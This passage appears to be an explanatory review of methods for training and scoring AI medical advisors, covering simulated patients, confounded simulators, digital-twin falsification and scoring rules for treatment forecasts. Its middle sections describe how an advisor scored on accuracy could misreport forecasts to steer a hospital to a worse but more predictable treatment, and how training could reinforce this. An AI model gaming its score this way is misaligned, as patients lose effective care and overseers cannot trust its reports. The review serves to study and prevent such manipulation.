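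*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother et al., 2026) applied a similar method to a patient's first psychiatric interview. It tested more thoroughly whether the skills carry over to people. In 60 matched pairs of consultations, 32 psychiatrists played the patients, and 15 others scored the transcripts without knowing which version of the model had produced them. These raters scored the trained version higher in 76.7% of the pairs. In a separate test on 256 deliberately difficult simulated patients, the trained version underestimated the urgency of a safety risk in 12.9% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the untrained version.

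Part of the gain may come from longer interviews. The trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview, compared with 8 for the untrained one, and the largest improvements were in history-taking, where asking more questions helps. Someone in distress would have less patience for 60 turns than an actor. The trained version also recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment in only 46.7% of the interviews with psychiatrists. Schmidgall and colleagues say the study shows competence in controlled settings, not outcomes in real care.

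### When the simulator learned from old records

A simulator can reward outcomes instead of conduct only if it predicts how patients respond to treatment. If it learns this from old records, it inherits their confounding. A world model trained on the hospital's records without severity would learn a survival rate of 0.67 on A and 0.82 on B, and simulating a million patients would only make the wrong answer more precise. The model would also look accurate, because with half the patients on each treatment it would predict overall survival of 0.745, which is what the hospital observed.

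Oberst and Sontag built a simple sepsis simulator to measure the damage done when records omit information that doctors used. It has four vital signs and three treatments, and a fifth of its patients have diabetes, which makes their blood sugar unstable. The simulated doctors saw every variable and treated nearly optimally, except in a random 5% of decisions. The researchers then deleted blood sugar and diabetes from the records of 1,000 patients, trained a world model on the remaining data and used it to find a treatment policy.

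The new policy scored higher than the doctors under both the world model and importance weighting, but it did worse than the doctors when the researchers ran it in the original simulator. As a precaution, they had set the world model to predict death for any treatment not seen in a given state, and the policy avoided all such treatments. This precaution protects against missing data, but the problem here was misleading data.

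Single-case simulation helped to find the fault. The researchers used the world model to simulate what would have happened to each recorded patient under the new policy. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would have gone home. One such patient's full record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while blood sugar was dangerously low. In the original simulator, patients go home only when all four signs are normal and treatment has stopped. The world model had no data on blood sugar or diabetes, and unstable blood sugar was fairly rare, so it learned that stopping treatment when the other three signs were normal would very probably send a patient home. These single-case predictions rested on an untestable Gumbel-max model, but a reviewer needed them only to choose which records to examine.

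Training on a simulator also favors treatments that the simulator overrates, just as training on old records favors treatments that happened to have lucky results. If 1,000 treatments all have a true survival rate of 0.70, and the simulator's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-looking treatment will have a predicted survival rate of about 0.86. Simulating more patients doesn't help, because the errors come from the simulator rather than from a small sample. The overestimate grows with the number of treatments compared, and an advisor that can invent new ones has far more than 1,000 to choose from.

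### Proving a simulator wrong

The hospital without severity data would choose the wrong simulator if it compared each one's predictions for B with the recorded results of patients who got B. A perfect simulator would predict 0.70 for a typical patient on B, but the records show 0.82, so the hospital would reject it in favour of the confounded one.

*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2023) examines what records can show about the accuracy of a digital twin, a simulator of a real process, such as a patient's physiology, that people use to plan interventions. In the paper, a twin is correct if, for every starting condition and every sequence of actions, its outcomes have the same distribution as the real ones would have. A correct twin therefore gets the averages and spreads right, but it may be wrong about an individual patient. Even so, no amount of ordinary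 records can show that a twin is correct without an assumption such as ignorability, because the records don't contain the outcomes of the sequences that patients didn't receive. Data from a randomised trial could show it for the sequences that the trial included.

Records can prove a twin wrong. Worst-case bounds put survival under "B for everyone" between 0.41 and 0.91, whatever the unrecorded facts were, so a twin that predicts 0.95 must be mistaken. Twins that predict 0.70 and 0.82 both pass this test, so passing is weak evidence that a twin is right.

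The test needs an extra rule when treatment has several steps. Suppose a hospital wants to check a twin's predictions for patients who get A twice and whose blood pressure rises after the first dose. Nobody knows whether patients who started on B would have had a rise on A. Cornish and colleagues keep these patients in the group and assume the worst-case outcome for them. They apply each condition only up to the point where a patient's actual treatment departed from the plan.

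Suppose 70 of 100 patients start on A and 30 start on B. Pressure rises in 50 of the 70. The other 20 drop out of the group and the 30 who started on B stay in, which leaves 80. If 40 of the 50 then get A again and 36 of those survive, the true survival rate under the plan lies between 36/80 = 0.45 and (36 + 40)/80 = 0.95. The lower bound assumes that none of the 40 patients whose treatment departed from the plan would have survived under it, and the upper bound assumes that all of them would have. The width of the range is those patients' share of the group, so the test is stricter in subgroups where doctors usually followed the plan.

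The researchers applied this to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using the records of 11,677 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They looked at the first four hours of intensive care and used 5% of the patients to choose what to test. To get useful ranges, they capped each measurement at its 20th and 80th percentiles. They then ran 1,442 tests, with a correction that keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.

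Pulse underestimated blood chloride, failing 24 of 94 tests, and overestimated sodium, failing 21 of 94. It also overestimated glucose and underestimated skin temperature. With older bounds that ignore what happens during treatment, it would have failed only one of 46 chloride tests. Similarity to the records was a poor guide to whether Pulse would fail. For bicarbonate, the test refuted Pulse in a group where its predictions were close to the recorded average, but not in another where they were further away.

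Developers can use such results to find what to repair, and users can learn which predictions to distrust, without assuming anything about why doctors chose the treatments they did. They must still assume that future patients will respond as past ones did. Pulse passed most of the 1,442 tests, but that doesn't make it accurate on the rest, and predicting four hours of blood chemistry is very different from predicting survival.

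The test is least useful for treatments that few patients received. If only 2% of a group received some course of treatment, the worst-case range covers 98% of the possible values, so almost no prediction can fail. These are also the most dangerous cases for training an advisor, because an advisor that searches a simulator for better treatments will often recommend courses that doctors rarely gave. The only way to check the simulator's predictions about those courses is to give them to some patients and observe the outcomes.

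## Scoring an advisor's recommendations and forecasts

A hospital can also ask the advisor to forecast the result of each treatment, choose the treatment with the best forecast, and score the advisor on what happens to the patient. The forecasts are useful only if they are honest, meaning that they match the advisor's own estimates. Economists and computer scientists have long studied how to pay human experts so that they report honestly, assuming that an expert reports whatever maximises the expected payment. Their results apply to an AI advisor to the extent that training makes it maximise its score.

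Suppose an advisor estimates that a treatment will succeed with probability q and reports the probability p. Let Y be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let the penalty be the squared error, (Y − p)². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so any false report raises the expected penalty. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

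The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the result is. A weather forecaster can't change it, but an advisor can if its forecasts determine which treatment the patient gets.

### When forecasts determine the choice

Suppose treatment A succeeds with probability 0.6 and treatment B with probability 0.1, and the advisor knows this. If it reports both numbers honestly, the hospital chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the hospital chooses B and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Nobody receives A, so the false forecast is never scored. The patients' chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but the advisor's record looks perfectly calibrated because it forecast 10% success for B and 10% of the patients on B recovered.

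The advisor would not benefit from overstating B. It would have to report more than 0.6 for B to exceed an honest 0.6 for A, and the hospital would then test the forecast for B. The expected penalty would be at least 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34.

Let b be the success probability of the better treatment and w that of the worse one. The difference between their expected penalties is

b(1 − b) − w(1 − w) = (b − w)(1 − b − w)

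When b and w add up to less than 1, this is positive and the advisor gains by steering the hospital to the worse treatment. In the earlier hospital example, the survival rates on A and B add up to 1.85 for mild patients and 1.10 for severe ones, so the advisor would score better by being honest in both groups. The danger is greatest in diseases that most patients don't survive on either treatment. If a treatment killed every patient, the advisor could predict each outcome with certainty and would receive no penalty.

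Asking for a single forecast causes similar trouble. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one kind of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. Forecasts of 90% and 20% are both wrong, because the first triggers the care and the second withholds it. The advisor minimizes its expected penalty by forecasting exactly 70%, which withholds the care and gives an expected penalty of 0.13. Any forecast that triggers the care has an expected penalty of at least 0.41.

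Whether a real model would learn to do this depends on its training. If it learns only from old records, its forecasts cannot affect the treatments in those records, so false forecasts don't improve its score. If training continues while its forecasts guide decisions, the policy gradient reinforces any forecast that led to a low penalty, including a false one. Hudson lists other ways the behavior could arise, such as a model searching for the forecast with the best expected score, or a market in which the models with the best accuracy records survive.

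### Why another accuracy score doesn't help

Squared error isn't the only scoring rule with this problem. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm considered a single expert and a decision maker who always takes the option with the best forecast. They proved that no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee both that the decision maker takes the best option and that the expert forecasts it honestly. A rule is symmetric if swapping the outcome labels leaves the scores unchanged, so it rewards accuracy regardless of which outcomes are good.

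With two outcomes, let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecast for an option that succeeds with probability q. A strictly proper rule makes G strictly convex, and symmetry means that G(q) = G(1 − q), so G is lowest at q = 0.5. G(0.1) therefore equals G(0.9), which is higher than G(0.6), so the expert expects a higher score when the decision maker takes B.

The same weakness affects decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option in a separate market, which pays them for improving on the previous forecast. The decision maker takes the option with the best final forecast and cancels the markets for the others.

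Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put the chance at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. The last trader agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. If the trader reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A and the trader expects a reward for improving the forecast for A. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls such manipulation costless after the event, because the manager cancels the market that contained the false forecast.

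The two developers' chances add up to more than 1, so a single advisor scored by squared error would have no reason to mislead the manager. Traders, by contrast, want the manager to choose the option whose forecast they have improved most.

### Giving every option some chance

The false forecast for A cost nothing because no patient would ever receive A. In their 2014 paper, Chen, Kash and colleagues solve this by having the decision maker choose at random, with some probability for every option. Let φ(d) be the probability of option d. If the decision maker takes d, the advisor gets its score for that forecast divided by φ(d). Its expected score is

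Σ_d φ(d) × (score for d) / φ(d) = Σ_d (score for d)

The probabilities cancel, as they do in importance weighting. The advisor's expected total score is the same as if the hospital could test every option on every patient, so influencing the choice can't raise it. Any strictly proper scoring rule then gives the highest expected score when all the forecasts are honest.

Suppose the hospital gives the treatment with the better forecast to 90% of patients and the other to 10%. The expected penalties are:

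| How the hospital chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | 0.05 reported for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always the better forecast | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 90% and 10%, ordinary penalty | 0.225 | 0.135 |
| 90% and 10%, penalty divided by probability | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The middle row shows that random choice isn't enough by itself. The hospital now tests the false forecast on one patient in ten, but the advisor still gains because the other nine receive the more predictable treatment.

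Chen, Kash and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't be strictly proper unless every option has some chance. Imagine two experts who disagree only about option C, and a decision maker who will never take C. Every possible report has the same expected score for both experts, so the same report is best for both. But it can't match both their beliefs, so at least one of them has no strict reason to be honest. (With a single expert there are exceptions, but only for rare combinations of forecasts.)

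Randomizing gives some patients a treatment the hospital expects to be worse. In the example, giving B to 10% of patients results in five fewer successes per 100 patients. Giving it to one patient in 1,000 would result in only one fewer success per 2,000 patients, but the hospital would have to multiply the penalty for B's forecast by 1,000. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* shows that the most the decision maker might have to pay grows without limit as the probability of any option approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves this risk to a third party.

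Insurance wouldn't help with training, where rare, enormous penalties make the signal very noisy. Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of training data, and that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random.

### Paying a share of the result

A hospital that only wants to know which treatment is best can pay the advisor a share of the result. Let u(Y) be the value of the outcome to the hospital, and let the payment be c × u(Y), where c is a positive constant. The expected payment for recommending option d is

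c × E[u(Y(d)) | X]

which is highest for the best option. In the example it is 0.6c for A and 0.1c for B. The hospital never needs to see what the other treatment would have done, because the advisor makes the comparison using its own estimates. An outcome reward is a share of this kind, so in expectation it rewards good recommendations even though it can't show whether any one recommendation helped.

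Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, ask whether the same payment can also reward an honest forecast for the recommended option. In their model, an expert recommends an option and forecasts its result, and the decision maker always follows the recommendation. A simple rule that works for success and failure pays

pY − p²/2

where p is the forecast. If the true probability is q, the expected payment is pq − p²/2. This is highest at p = q, where it equals q²/2. The advisor can therefore expect 0.18 for recommending A and forecasting 0.6, but at most 0.005 for recommending B. Exaggerating A's chance as 0.9 would lower the expected payment to 0.135. The rule escapes Othman and Sandholm's result because it isn't symmetric: an honest forecast earns more when success is likelier.

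In effect, an advisor that forecasts p buys p shares in the patient's success for a total of p²/2. Each share pays 1 if the treatment succeeds, so it is worth q on average. Each further share costs slightly more than the last, so the advisor stops buying when the next one would cost q, and the number it holds reveals its estimate. Owning shares also gives it a reason to recommend the best treatment. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, every proper rule amounts to giving or selling shares in this way, at prices that don't depend on the option recommended.

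They also prove that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty about only one feature of the recommended option's results, their expected utility. Suppose two options have equal expected utility, but an honest forecast earns a higher expected score for one of them, perhaps because its result is more predictable. If the other option became slightly better, the advisor would still score higher on average by recommending the more predictable one, which is now worse. A proper rule must therefore give both options the same expected score when their expected utilities are equal.

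This limitation matters when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose recovery has a utility of 1, disability 0.5 and death 0. One treatment leaves every patient disabled, and another cures half and kills half. Both have an expected utility of 0.5. A patient would want to know which kind of treatment the advisor was recommending, but no proper rule of this type can strictly reward the advisor for revealing this.

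The results largely carry over to settings with several experts. The rule generally can't let any expert profit when the project goes badly, because an expert who had bet against the project would gain by recommending a bad option. That rules out short-selling, which is how critics usually profit in a stock market. A strictly proper rule also has to pay experts whose information turns out to be useless.

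### What a share requires

A share works only if the hospital can assign a numerical value to every outcome. If the reward depends on survival but not disability, an advisor will prefer a treatment that saves one more patient in 100 and disables 20 more. Hudson objects that people often struggle to specify their utility, and that outcomes can change what people value or how well they can report it. For example, an advisor rewarded for patients' later satisfaction would have a reason to favour drugs that make people easier to satisfy.

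The advisor must also have no other stake in the choice. Suppose its reward is 1 for survival plus a bonus when doctors approve of the recommendation. A mild patient survives with probability 0.95 on A and 0.90 on B, so the advisor would recommend the worse drug if the average bonus were more than 0.05 higher for B. Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a proposal by Craig Boutilier to compensate experts for choices that go against their interests. The proposal concerns forecasts of events that the decision doesn't affect, and the decision maker would need to know how much the expert stands to lose.

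Finally, training requires enough cases. A human expert who already knows that treatment A is better needs only an incentive to say so, and a small share provides one. An AI advisor in training also has to learn from its rewards which treatment is better, and that can take thousands of patients.

### Scoring two advisors against each other

Hudson's proposal avoids both random choice and the need to put a number on every outcome. Two advisors forecast the result of every treatment. For each treatment, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast, and it gives the patient the treatment that then looks best. Each advisor's score is the other's penalty minus its own. If they forecast p₁ and p₂ for a treatment that succeeds with probability q, the expected score of advisor 1 is

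[q(1 − q) + (p₂ − q)²] − [q(1 − q) + (p₁ − q)²] = (p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The unpredictability of the treatment, q(1 − q), cancels because both advisors forecast the same result. Neither gains from steering the hospital to a predictable treatment. With success probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, the expected scores are:

| Forecasts (honest unless stated) | Treatment given | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 |
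|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Advisor 1 reports 0.05 for A | A | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Advisor 1 reports 0.90 for B | B | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Both report 0.05 for A | B | 0 | 0 |

If both advisors understate A, the hospital gives the wrong treatment. But either advisor could earn 0.30 by switching to an honest forecast, which would make the hospital choose A. The joint lie is therefore not an equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no advisor can gain by changing only its own report. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the hospital takes the best option and every advisor forecasts that option honestly. Forecasts for the other options may still be wrong, though the advisors gain nothing by falsifying them. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve this result.

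Hudson's 2024 version of the paper adds that if the decision maker does choose at random, only acceptable options need a chance of being selected. The advisors then have a strict incentive to be honest about those options, and the decision maker doesn't have to risk a catastrophic one. For a long list of options, the decision maker can repeatedly split the list in half, compare the halves and keep the better one, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 options.

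Two copies of the same model might be a weak safeguard, however. If they always make the same report, both score zero regardless of its content. The scheme relies on one copy giving a different report to gain the available 0.30.

The proof also assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, honesty may not be the best reply to an honest rival. Suppose only advisor 1 knows that A succeeds with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.1, while advisor 2 honestly estimates 0.40 and 0.45. If advisor 1 is honest too, the hospital chooses A and advisor 1 earns 0.01. If advisor 1 reports 0 for A, the hospital relies on advisor 2's forecasts and chooses B, and advisor 1 earns 0.1225 because its forecast for B is more accurate. The patient's chance of success falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

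Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. To make the incentive to manipulate as strong as possible, training explicitly accounted for how a forecast would change the decision. Under ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became more accurate, but accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early rise, and the decision maker's utility levelled off. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and utility both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. When the two forecasts differed, it removed manipulation faster and more completely than training that only took away the reward for it.

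These results are encouraging, but both forecasters came from the same network, and any differences between them arose only because the program randomly switched off parts of it. This setup poorly represents an advisor that has information its rival lacks. In the main experiments, the simulated decision maker also gave every action some chance of being chosen, which itself discourages false forecasts.

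### Can an observer tell who knows more?

Sometimes the advisor gives only recommendations, not forecasts, and the decision maker doesn't always follow them. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether an outside observer can eventually tell which of the two is better informed. In the paper's main example, a government and an opposition each name an option in every period, but the observer sees only the result of the government's choice. Either the government or the opposition knows everything the other knows, plus information that would lead to better decisions.

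If both name only the option they think best, the record may not contain the answer. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always yields 2, while a risky one yields 1 or 3. The table shows the true chance that the risky option would yield 3 in each of two worlds.

| Share of periods | Decision maker | Advisor | If the advisor knows more | If the decision maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Safe | Safe | 0 | 0.4 |
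| 1/3 | Safe | Risky | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | Risky | Risky | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The observer sees the risky option's result only in the last row, where the two worlds are identical, so the observer couldn't tell which world this is from any amount of data. When the advisor and the decision-maker disagree, following the advisor would raise the average result from 2 to 2.6 in one world and lower it to 1.8 in the other.

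Babichenko then supposes that the decision maker and the advisor care only about being selected as the better informed, and studies scoring tests. Such a test scores each period using the two choices and the observed result, and selects one party based on the average score. If the two choose simultaneously, one of these tests always identifies the better-informed party in the long run. All results are positive, and with two options, this test's score is the observed result if the choices match and minus that result if they differ. The test selects the decision maker if the average is zero or more, and the advisor otherwise.

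Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1, and a coin toss in each period determines which is which. If only the advisor knows the result, the decision maker has to guess, and the advisor names the option worth 1. Half the time the decision maker has also chosen that option, and the score is +1. The other half, the decision maker has chosen the option worth 9, and the score is −9. The average score is −4, so the test selects the advisor. If only the decision maker knows the result, they can keep the average score at zero, whatever the advisor names, by choosing the option worth 9 one time in ten. The test then selects the decision maker.

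The general proof uses the same idea. A decision maker keeps the advisor from exploiting the score by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected result. A decision maker who doesn't know which option is better can't choose these probabilities, so a better-informed advisor can exploit the score.

The test rewards bad decisions and bad advice. In the example, the advisor won by naming the option it knew to be worse. If both know which option is worth 9, the decision maker takes it only one time in ten, for an average result of 1.8. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half of the best achievable result. Tossing a coin already guarantees half. The proof shows that to identify the better-informed party, the decision maker must randomize between the options, and therefore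 often takes the worse one.

In a hospital, the advisor normally speaks before the doctor decides. Babichenko proves that no scoring test works in general for choices made in sequence, whoever goes first. A test does work when the advisor goes first and one option has a known, certain result. A doctor who knows that the advice is wrong can then prove it by taking the risky option, because its result shows which option was better. But if the advisor wrongly recommended the risky option, the doctor must knowingly take a bad risk to prove it, since choosing the safe option would prove nothing. If the doctor decides first and takes the safe option, the advisor can't prove that the risky one would have been better.

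More flexible tests can do better when choices are simultaneous. The observer can reserve periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on for the identification test, which takes up only 100 of the first 10,000 periods. In the other periods, good results slightly raise the decision maker's chance of being selected, which gives them a reason to decide well. But Babichenko shows that when the decision maker goes first, no well-behaved test can both identify the better-informed party and reward the best decisions. An ignorant advisor can invent the private information that a knowledgeable one would have, since nobody will test it.

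These theorems fit doctors and AI advisors only loosely. A doctor sees the patient, and an advisor may know more about thousands of similar cases, so neither has all of the other's information. Both normally care about more than winning the comparison. The main tests also use averages over an unlimited number of periods.

It is much easier to identify the better party when both give forecasts as well as choices. In Babichenko's version, both parties forecast the result of the option the decision maker takes, and the observer selects the party whose forecasts have the smaller average squared error. An advisor that doesn't yet know the choice gives a forecast for each option. Another solution is to let both parties make some of the decisions and compare their average results. A hospital could do this by randomly assigning some patients to the doctor's choice and others to the advisor's.
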